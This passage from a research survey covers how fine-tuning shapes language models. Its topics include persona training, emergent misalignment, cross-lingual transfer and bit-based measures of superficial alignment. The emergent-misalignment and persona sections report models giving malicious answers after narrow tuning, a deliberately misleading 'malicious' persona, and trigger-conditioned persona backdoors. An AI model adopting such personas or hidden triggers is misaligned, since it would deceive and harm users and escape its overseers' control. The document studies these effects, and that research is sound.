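The researchers then tested false claims that were widely accepted in the persona's time, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether. They put each claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The tuned models defended these claims only 14.2% of the time. They defended claims that were both true and accepted in that period 64.9% of the time, so they weren't just giving in to any challenge. The models often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character.

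Sturgeon and colleagues also applied a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Tuning raised the scores of false beliefs from the persona's era by only 0.05. The probe may be picking up how plausible a statement sounds rather than what the model treats as true, but its result agrees with the model's behaviour, which also indicates that the model learned to talk like Darwin without adopting his view of the world.

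### Open Character Training

Developers of commercial assistants want a character that lasts through any conversation, and most of them keep their methods private. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a full method and used it to give three small assistant models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. It works as follows:

1. Write a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
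2. Have a larger model answer prompts in that character, and have the small model answer the same prompts as usual. Train the small model to prefer the in-character answers. The prompts come from LIMA's dataset and from a new set related to the constitution.
3. Have the resulting model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and hold 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then fine-tune it on these texts.

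The team compared the method with two that take less compute: a system prompt describing the character, and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it generates text. To test how firmly each character held, they told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, then used a classifier to predict the persona from the reply. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering preserved the character much better on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but did poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Character training was the most reliable on average.

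The self-written texts in the third step made a clear difference. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, and the tuned model continued after the user said "Tell me more". On Llama, the classifier's accuracy score (from 0 to 1) was 0.79 for a model trained only through the second step and 0.95 for the fully trained one.

An LLM judge also compared the coherence of the replies. The table shows how often it preferred the fully trained model.

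| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Activation steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| Training without the third step | 77% | 75% | 88% |

These win rates may be too high because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the larger model whose answers the small models learned to imitate. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and would like human raters to check the results.

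Persona training reportedly had little effect on general ability, except with the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for misleading answers. That persona lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4% to 53.9%. But on Qwen, both of the well-meaning personas tested also changed some scores, lowering accuracy on TruthfulQA by about seven points and raising it by more than ten on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

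Character training also had a stronger effect than ordinary role-play tuning in Sturgeon and colleagues' tests. Llama 3.3 70B defended the false beliefs of its persona's era 62% of the time after character training, compared with 14% after role-play tuning on 300 examples. The character-trained model also denied modern facts much more often than the original model did. The two methods used very different amounts of data, so the amount of training, as well as the kind, may explain the difference between them.

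### Emergent misalignment

A fine-tune can also change a model's character by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it isn't specific to code. The team made sets of 6,000 questions in areas such as health, law, car maintenance and personal finance, with either correct or incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of the incorrect sets, but not after training on the correct ones. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model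 answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

"Broad" here refers to the range of subjects, and most answers usually remain normal. When Sturgeon and colleagues reproduced the effect in three open models, between 6% and 12.6% of answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before the tuning. Wang and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter model that reached 40%. The effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations on each question before the narrow tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers, which suggests that the outcome depends on what the model already contained.

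The OpenAI researchers looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. They searched for features that became more active after the bad training. The most influential one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the tuned models. Other influential features related to sarcasm and satire.

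In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Harmless data can have a similar effect if it points to a particular person. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), put innocuous biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B as questions and answers. After five to ten facts, without any training, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts. One version was meant to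 show the persona everywhere, and another only when the prompt contained a trigger.

### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out in detail a possible common explanation for these results, and credits earlier writers with the idea. To predict text written by and about people, a base model has to learn to simulate many characters. Post-training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, because some characters would be more likely than others to give the answer it contains.

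In its strictest form, the hypothesis treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule. Take two possible characters, a saboteur and a careful programmer. After an example with request x and answer y,

new odds of saboteur = old odds × p(y | x, saboteur) / p(y | x, careful programmer).

Suppose the odds that a piece of code was written by a saboteur rather than a careful programmer start at 1 to 1,000. If a saboteur writes flawed code half the time and a careful programmer does so 5% of the time, each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 10, and after three the two are equally likely. These numbers are invented, and real fine-tuning needs far more examples. A saboteur would also behave differently outside programming, which explains why training on flawed code changes the model's behavior there too.

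The formula also fits the shape of the results with biographical facts. If every fact multiplies the odds of the persona by the same amount, its probability rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off as facts are added. Berczi and colleagues measured such an S-shaped curve, with the halfway point at about six facts.

A better test keeps the answers the same and changes only what they imply. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, a careful programmer would write it too, so the ratio in the formula is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same insecure code, paired with explicit requests for it, don't become broadly misaligned. The hypothesis also helps explain why training on recipes or poems let a base model act as a general assistant, since an ordinary helpful writer could have produced either.

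Studies of models' activations support the claim that the characters come from pretraining. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or malice. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes these vectors as controlling a model's character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in a base model's pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an "Assistant Axis" that separates assistant-like behaviour from other characters. This axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

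Fine-tuning can change the assistant's persona even when the training examples don't show the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that tuning a model on third-person stories about human characters can give the assistant the characters' traits, such as a habit of talking about crows in response to a trigger. This fits earlier evidence that pretraining text about AI can influence how an assistant behaves.

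### What selection doesn't explain

Narrow tuning also leaves a cruder trace in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took the first five tokens of ordinary web pages and compared models' activations on them before and after tuning. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training data. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, the difference corresponded to words such as "cat" and "kitty".

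An AI agent given these differences and asked what each of 33 models had trained on identified the general aim for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Removing the difference made tuned models worse at predicting their training data but made two of the three tested better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, and broad chat tuning left almost none. One effect of narrow tuning is therefore to push the model towards one subject all the time, whatever character it is playing. Conclusions from such models may not apply to an assistant tuned on LIMA's varied examples.

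How far a persona spreads also depends on which layers are trained. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), researchers trained three neighbouring layers or blocks at a time. Training earlier layers made an unsafe persona spread more readily to other subjects in all ten subject pairs tested. Depth made little difference for sycophancy. The idea that training examples act as evidence about a character doesn't predict either result, because the examples were the same at every depth.

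Marks and colleagues themselves report another awkward result. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the outcome the Assistant would prefer a probability of about 50%. If tuning had changed only the Assistant's character, it shouldn't have affected the model's prediction of the user's coin flip. One explanation they offer is that the Assistant's traits leak into other text the model writes.

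They also point out that a small share of a tuned model's internal features are new, and that the strict Bayesian version is probably too strong. The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Human-like behaviour counts as evidence of a simulated character, and Marks and colleagues usually attribute bizarre behaviour to a poor simulation. Predictions made in advance, such as the effect of asking for insecure code, are therefore more persuasive than explanations of behaviour already observed.

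### Cheap to install, broad in effect

A persona is superficial in the sense that it takes little data to install. Three hundred examples can give a model a historical figure's voice, and a few thousand examples on a narrow subject can make it malicious on unrelated ones. Removing the malice can take even less data. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad change in character was easier to reverse than the coding habit that had caused it.

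Fine-tuning on a small dataset can still change a model deeply. In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, an emergently misaligned Llama 3.3 70B defended 56% of its false claims under challenge and reasoned consistently from 82% of them. Its truth-probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, more than five times as much as scores for Darwin-era beliefs rose after role-play tuning. The two tests used different statements, but the gap remained when the researchers trained a character model on the same amount of data. They suggest that role-play tuning selects a character the model already has, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's picture of the world.

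## Does English training data carry over to other languages?

Most instruction datasets, including LIMA's, are in English. If tuning mainly teaches a base model to behave as an assistant, the language of the examples shouldn't matter much, and a model tuned in English should also answer questions in Portuguese. Researchers test this by tuning a model only or mostly on English examples, then prompting it in other languages.

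A good test separately scores whether a reply is in the right language, whether it is helpful and whether it is correct, because a single overall grade can hide a failure. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* that LLM judges often ignore the language of a reply, even when the prompt tells them not to. A fluent English answer to a Hindi question could therefore get a high grade and be useless to the person who asked.

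### Scoring language, helpfulness and accuracy

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned Llama 2 on Dolly's 15,000 English examples or LIMA's 1,000. Native or fluent speakers scored each quality from 0 to 2 in replies to 30 prompts in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. "Other" in the table is the average for the three non-English languages. Tower 7B is Llama 2 7B after further pretraining on ten languages.

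| Base model | Tuning data | Right language, other | Helpful, English | Helpful, other | Accurate, English | Accurate, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly, English | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly, with translations | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Llama 2 13B | LIMA, English | 1.27 | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly, English | 1.71 | 1.87 | 1.19 | 1.90 | 1.42 |
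| Tower 7B | Dolly, English | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.87 | 1.31 |

After instruction tuning on Dolly's English examples, Llama 2 13B usually answered in the user's language, but its helpfulness score in other languages was about three quarters of its English score. It was also less accurate in those languages. The model explained the rules of American sports well in English but often made them up in the other languages, so it had learned the facts but couldn't reliably use them in every language. Neither multilingual pretraining nor translated examples fixed this, although both made the model more likely to reply in the right language.

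Training on LIMA's examples worked about as well as training on Dolly's in English but much worse in other languages, where the LIMA-trained model often replied in English or wrote incoherently. GPT-3.5 rated this model's helpfulness in the other languages at 1.52, far above the 0.94 from human raters, because GPT-3.5 favours long answers. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute the model's poor results in other languages to the small number of LIMA examples. But LIMA's examples also differ from Dolly's in length and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

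The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, also mattered. In full fine-tuning on Dolly, a rate of 10⁻⁵ worked well. At 10⁻⁶ some replies had little to do with the request, and at 10⁻⁴ the model mixed languages and misspelled more words. A developer who tested only in English could easily miss this damage. When trained on LIMA's data, the model overfitted to English at all three rates.

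### How many examples in other languages?

Shaham and colleagues had more success with PaLM 2-S, which Google had pretrained on hundreds of languages. They combined LIMA's examples with 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations, and machine-translated them all into 11 other languages. They then tuned a separate model on each language. When they checked 240 replies to prompts in languages the models hadn't been tuned on, 239 were in the language of the prompt.

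Next, they replaced 40 of the English examples, under 1% of the set, with examples in the 11 other languages, an average of fewer than four per language. An LLM judge compared the resulting model with models tuned entirely in the test language, and the resulting model's scores in those 11 languages rose substantially. In another experiment they added only five languages, and scores also rose in six languages that the tuning data didn't include. The added examples can't have taught the model those six languages, so they must have made it better at using what it had learned in pretraining.

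A model trained on the whole set, divided evenly among 12 languages, matched or beat the single-language models in 8 of the 12, with a twelfth as many examples in each language. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) had similarly found in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, using translations of the Alpaca data, that one multilingual model did as well as a separate model for each language, or better, with the same amount of computation.

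Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, asked how many languages a model pretrained mostly on English needs to be tuned on. They started with 3,200 English conversations, replaced 200 of them with Spanish ones, then another 200 with Russian ones, and so on up to six languages. They tuned Llama 2 7B on each mixture and had GPT-3.5 grade the replies from 1 to 6. Any reply in the wrong language automatically got a 1.

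For languages with a reasonable amount of pretraining text, scores jumped when Spanish was added to the mixture and levelled off once Russian was added. Languages outside the mixture gained about as much as those in it. The number of languages mattered more than the number of examples in each. The pattern also held for Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and, in the few languages it could handle, Falcon 7B. But adding languages did not consistently improve scores on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where the answer is a single letter. Much of the improvement in chat therefore probably came from replying in the right language, which the grading rule rewarded heavily.

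Kew and colleagues conclude that a second language is necessary, while Llama 2 13B did fairly well with English alone in Chirkova and Nikoulina's tests. Differences in training may explain the disagreement. Kew and colleagues ran 2,000 steps with 64 sequences each, which is about 40 passes through 3,200 conversations, so the model had many chances to learn that replies are always in English. But PaLM 2-S trained for up to about 55 passes and still replied in the user's language, which Shaham and colleagues tentatively attribute to its multilingual pretraining.

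### Answering in the wrong language

Language confusion occurs when a model replies in a language the user didn't want, or switches to one partway through. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for it in 15 languages. A reply passes if every line is in the right language.

On prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the base version of Llama 2 70B passed 98.5% of the time. Meta's chat version, which tends to reply in English, passed only 6.0%. For Llama 3 70B, the rate fell from 94.7% to 12.1%. These figures suggest that tuning centred on English can override a base model's useful tendency to stay in the language of the prompt. They don't show that the base model is a better assistant, because it can pass by continuing the prompt without answering it.

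Marchisio and colleagues reproduced a milder version of the effect with the base model of Cohere's Command R. The table shows pass rates when the user writes in a language, and when the user asks in English for a reply in another language.

| Treatment of the base model | Reply in the prompt's language | Reply in a requested language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 95.0% |
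| English fine-tuning | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuning with 10% other languages | 98.3% | 78.2% |

Tuning on English data made the model worse at replying in the user's language but much better at using another language when explicitly asked. Making a tenth of the data non-English nearly eliminated replies in the wrong language in ordinary use. Putting five examples in the prompt worked at least as well without changing any weights, so the base model could already reply in the right language.

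Token probabilities support this. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where Qwen3 8B was at risk of switching languages. The model ranked a token in the wrong language first 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among its top three 99.29% of the time. Lin and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models showed a similar pattern, in which the better option was nearly always available but not always ranked first.

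A model trained in English can also default to a language other than English. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that after Qwen2 was trained in English to forget certain information, it answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Llama 2 showed no such language confusion.

Newer models, especially large ones, are better at replying in the right language. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B passed 99.0% of Marchisio and colleagues' tests across the 15 languages, compared with 46.0% for Llama 3's. Further English tuning can still bring the problem back in smaller models. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), English-only training to refuse harmful requests cut an 8B Llama model's rate of replying in the right language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while a 70B model stayed close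 to 100%. Results also depend on what counts as language confusion. *TLPO* (2026), which tries to fix the problem in four small models, reports results with and without counting English words as errors.

### Shared meaning and a late choice of language

One explanation for transfer is that a model represents meaning in much the same way for every language and determines the language of its reply in later layers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) looked for this in Llama 2 with the logit lens, which applies the output layer to the activations of earlier layers to see what token they would produce. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave the English word "flower", and the correct Chinese character became the top prediction only near the final layer. The paper interprets this to mean that the model works with concepts closer to English words than to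 words in other languages, not that it literally translates into English first.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the order of these steps by intervening in the model. They took sentences that the base model Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction but badly in another. At one layer at a time, they copied the activations at the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one. As a control, they copied activations from a different sentence. Three things happened at different depths of the 34-layer model:

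- **Layers 15 and 16.** When the successful run was a translation into English, copying its activations usually switched the output to English. Activations from the wrong sentence worked just as well, so they carried the choice of English but not the content.
- **Layer 17.** The content began to transfer. On a reading test with four options per question, copying from the same question in a language the model handled well raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question left it at 26%, about the level of guessing.
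- **Layer 24.** The model settled on a particular language other than English.

The order was the same in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the exact layers differed.

Models don't need English to develop shared representations. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on web text in up to five languages and broke their activations into features. They measured how multilingual each feature was by its entropy,

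H = −Σ p_l · log p_l,

where p_l is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, H is 0 for a feature active in only one language, about 0.43 for one split evenly between two, and 1 for one split evenly among all five. In the 12-layer models, features were most multilingual in the middle layers, even in a model trained without any English. Changing a few features in the last layers could switch the output to another language.

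Anthropic reports features common to English, French and Chinese in its Claude models. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found shared grammatical mechanisms across 15 languages, with more sharing between similar languages.

This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim about format. If English examples change how the shared layers process a request, they should change how those layers process a French request too, and the later layers can put the answer into French. As a refinement, Kew and colleagues propose that a little multilingual data also teaches the model to match its output language to the input.

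But the link to instruction tuning is still indirect, because these experiments didn't trace what English instruction data changes inside a model. An earlier layer-by-layer comparison found that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights most near the output. If those layers also determine the language of the response, that could explain why English tuning disrupts it so easily.

### When the base model barely knows the language

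Llama 2's pretraining data contained so little Greek, Hindi and Icelandic that Meta didn't list their shares. Multilingual tuning taught Kew and colleagues' 7B model to reply in these languages, according to language-detection software, but most of the replies were nonsense. Llama 3 8B, which was pretrained on over seven times as much data, gave better replies in Greek and Hindi, but its Icelandic was still poor.

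Pretraining limits how good a reply can be, but the amount of pretraining text in a language doesn't predict whether a model will reply in that language. The table combines Kew and colleagues' figures for Llama 2's pretraining data with Marchisio and colleagues' results for the 70B chat version.

| Language | Share of pretraining data | Replies in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.17% | 59.0% |
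| Spanish | 0.13% | 95.7% |
| Russian | 0.13% | 88.9% |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 10.5% |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 17.0% |
| Korean | 0.06% | 0.0% |

Script doesn't explain the differences either, since Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet and Russian doesn't. An unfamiliar script can still make a language harder to process, though. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the early layers then had to reassemble.

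More text in the target language should help, but many languages have little. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof text, which wasn't enough, so it relied partly on machine-translated instructions. Translation can also help in pretraining. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) translated 200 million tokens of English educational documents into Swahili, and further pretraining on the translations improved results in African languages substantially more than the English originals did. Swahili, however, is one of the better-documented African languages. *InstructLR* (2025) notes that current benchmarks leave out the languages with the least data, so published scores probably overstate how well models perform across languages.

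When a small dataset gives weak results in other languages, its size isn't always the reason. *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) tuned a 7B European model on a multilingual version of LIMA and on Bactrian-X, a larger synthetic dataset. Bactrian-X gave better results, and the paper concludes that the superficial alignment hypothesis "does not generally hold for midsized LLMs". But a sample of Bactrian-X the same size as the LIMA set also gave better results than LIMA, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

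### Newer models and instruction data in pretraining

Tuning in more than one language still helps recent models. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) reports 220 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 base models, on school mathematics and on calling software tools. The table shows the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding translations of the English examples into one other language.

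| Test language | Mathematics | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | +8.4 | +9.3 |
| Other languages not used in training | +1.6 | +3.4 |
| English | +3.4 | +0.9 |

The 1.6-point gain amounts to only four of the 250 test problems. Adding more languages usually helped further, but models still gained little in low-resource languages very different from those in the training data. The mathematics sets had 10,000 examples per language, so these results apply to skill training rather than to teaching format with a small dataset.

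Skills learned in English also transfer less reliably with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than with reinforcement learning. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) found that models trained by SFT often showed weak or negative transfer to Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, while those trained by reinforcement learning more often improved. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that even after reinforcement learning in many languages, models rewarded for reasoning in English scored 6.6 points higher than those rewarded for reasoning in the user's language.

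Some of the transfer in recent models, including the base models that Dhaliwal and colleagues tuned, may come from multilingual instruction data in pretraining. Llama 2 gives a better estimate of transfer without such data, because Meta says its pretraining data ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. After English tuning, Llama 2 kept about three quarters of its helpfulness in French, Portuguese and Russian. Harrasse and colleagues' models also developed shared representations from web text without a dedicated instruction dataset.

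A good deal of transfer therefore seems possible without assistant text in pretraining, at least for well-documented languages. None of these studies measured it properly, which would require pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with multilingual instructions and one without, and tuning both on the same English examples.

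## What does "superficial" mean?

Zhou and colleagues called alignment superficial because 1,000 examples seemed to be enough for it. Chen and colleagues used the same word for whatever a model can learn by retraining its output layer alone. A change can easily be small in one of these ways and large in the other. Researchers use "superficial" in at least six senses, calling a change superficial if:

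- a few examples are enough to produce it
- it alters only a few parameters
- a prompt alone can produce it
- it affects only the style of the answers
- it happens near the model's output
- it is easily undone.

### How the senses come apart

LIMA used only 1,000 training examples, but training on them could change all 65 billion of the model's weights. By contrast, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and trained just 13 numbers (26 bytes). Fixed random matrices turned these numbers into changes throughout the network. Reinforcement learning on the 13 numbers raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. But it used all 7,500 of the benchmark's training problems, with four attempts per problem in each of three passes, or about 90,000 attempts.

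Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on a worked solution makes the model absorb every token, including irrelevant wording, while a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which only concerns whether the answer was right. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because the paper also reports another group's score of 88.2% for the same untrained model. The parameters may not need to be chosen carefully, since *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

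A prompt can supply knowledge as well as change style. In the tests on recent news, models could answer questions about an event when the prompt stated it. A change of style can also take a lot of data. The ChatGPT imitators trained on up to 150 million tokens and learned little beyond ChatGPT's style. A change near the output can still be large, since an output layer can have over a hundred million weights. Safety training can be shallow in the last sense, meaning that it is easily lost afterwards, even when developers have used a great deal of data and computation.

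A change can also leave a model's knowledge intact and still begin far from the output. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written a set of German texts. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could distinguish the two kinds of text, but the models' own answers did not, and often favored the wrong source. Post-training made the answers worse on average.

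Post-training had the opposite effect when models judged whether negated statements were true. The classifiers showed that every model represented the truth of these statements almost perfectly, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers, a failure that post-training corrected.

To locate these changes, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. In both models that had a checkpoint for every training stage, the change in judging authorship came from the early layers. The improvement on negated statements came from the middle layers. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues cite work that traces instruction following to the final layers. Laubrock concludes that the results largely fit the hypothesis with regard to how the text is represented, but that the change isn't confined to the last stages of processing. The German texts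 aren't public, so other researchers can repeat only the tests on negation.

### Measuring superficiality in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to put the arguments from few examples, few parameters and prompts on a single scale, the amount of information someone would have to add to a model to make it good at a task.

In their definition, a task T consists of a distribution of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring the outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches it:

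C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also read a model's weights θ, the complexity becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, given θ) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to parse English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. A program with access to a language model might only need to show the model a sample problem before each question. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

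The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a model but need only a short program given a pretrained model.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the team builds programs and measures them. Each is a Python script, usually with a file of data. The model's weights and standard software libraries don't count toward the length. The team builds programs in three ways:

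- **From examples.** The file contains training examples. The script trains the model on them and then runs it on the test questions.
- **From an adapter.** The file contains the trained numbers of a LoRA adapter, normally at 16 bits each. At that rate, the rank-16 adapter for Qwen3 1.7B, with its 17.4 million numbers, would take about 278 million bits.
- **From a prompt.** The file contains a prompt, which the script puts before each test question.

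The model itself compresses the examples and prompts through arithmetic coding, which uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. A token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10.

When the program contains training examples, it decodes one batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decode the next. Later batches take fewer bits to encode as the model learns to predict them. Examples that the model could already predict take almost no bits, so the program's length mostly reflects what is new to the model.

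### From 4,358 bits to six gigabytes

The team tested SmolLM3 3B, a small open model, and two sizes of Olmo 3. It mostly used checkpoints from the end of the first training stage, before midtraining, which avoids much of the instruction data developers add later. The table gives some of the results. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches a reference, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Task | Program length (bits) | Score |
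|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, pretrained | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretrained | GSM8K | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretrained | GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretrained | IFEval | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretrained | English to French | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU |
| SmolLM3, pretrained | GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 58.4% |
| SmolLM3, post-trained | GSM8K | about 10⁴ | about 83% |

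Without help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 BLEU on translation. Most of the shortest programs used prompts, the medium-length ones used training examples, and the longest used adapters. If the 4,358-bit program is a prompt, its script takes up 3,704 bits, which leaves 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, for the compressed text.

Further accuracy costs far more. Raising Olmo 3 32B's score from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits.

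Pretraining makes a large difference. When the team applied the same methods to Olmo 3 7B with random weights, the best GSM8K score was 1.1%. The best IFEval score was higher, at 26.6%, presumably because even nonsense can satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas.

Post-training greatly shortens the programs. Before post-training, SmolLM3 needed a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K. Afterwards, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (a little over a kilobyte) barely improved the score further. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that this is what it means for post-training to bring existing knowledge to the surface.

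### Replies to earlier work

Lambert, like Raghavendra and colleagues, objects that a few examples aren't enough to saturate performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score, so a task can need very little information to reach 72% accuracy and a great deal to reach 90%. Under this definition the hypothesis doesn't require saturation, but they accept the critics' evidence that small datasets often fall well short of the best possible score. Even the longest programs didn't raise Olmo 3 32B's score much beyond 78.4%.

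They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining only the output layer is an inefficient way to add information. At 16 bits each, Llama 2 7B's 131 million output weights take up 2.1 billion bits, about 480,000 times the length of the 4,358-bit program. When they tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, it produced neither short programs nor high scores. They also see no reason why only linear changes should count as superficial. Both groups can be right about mathematics, because a short prompt affects every layer and so may easily bring out a skill that retraining the output layer can't.

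The same approach also changes how to interpret BitDelta, which compresses a tuned model's weight delta to about one bit per weight, or about 875 megabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. But a program that contains the training script and dataset can rebuild the delta by training the base model again.

Suppose the model can compress LIMA's 750,000 tokens to 3 bits each. The dataset is then 2.25 million bits, or about 280 kilobytes, and the one-bit delta is about 3,100 times larger. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar comparison between SmolLM3's 3 billion weights and their largest dataset, which is 30 million bits. A one-bit delta is a good way to store a tuned model, but its size can greatly overstate how much information the tuning added.

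### Problems with the measure

Every length in the table is an upper bound, because someone may find a shorter program. The method can therefore show that a task needs little information, but not that it needs a lot. For example, the 5 × 10¹⁰-bit program for SmolLM3 is almost exactly the size of the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so it evidently contains a complete retrained copy of the model. By the argument used against BitDelta, a program containing the training data instead could repeat the training and reach the same score with about 3 × 10⁷ bits, less than a thousandth of the length.

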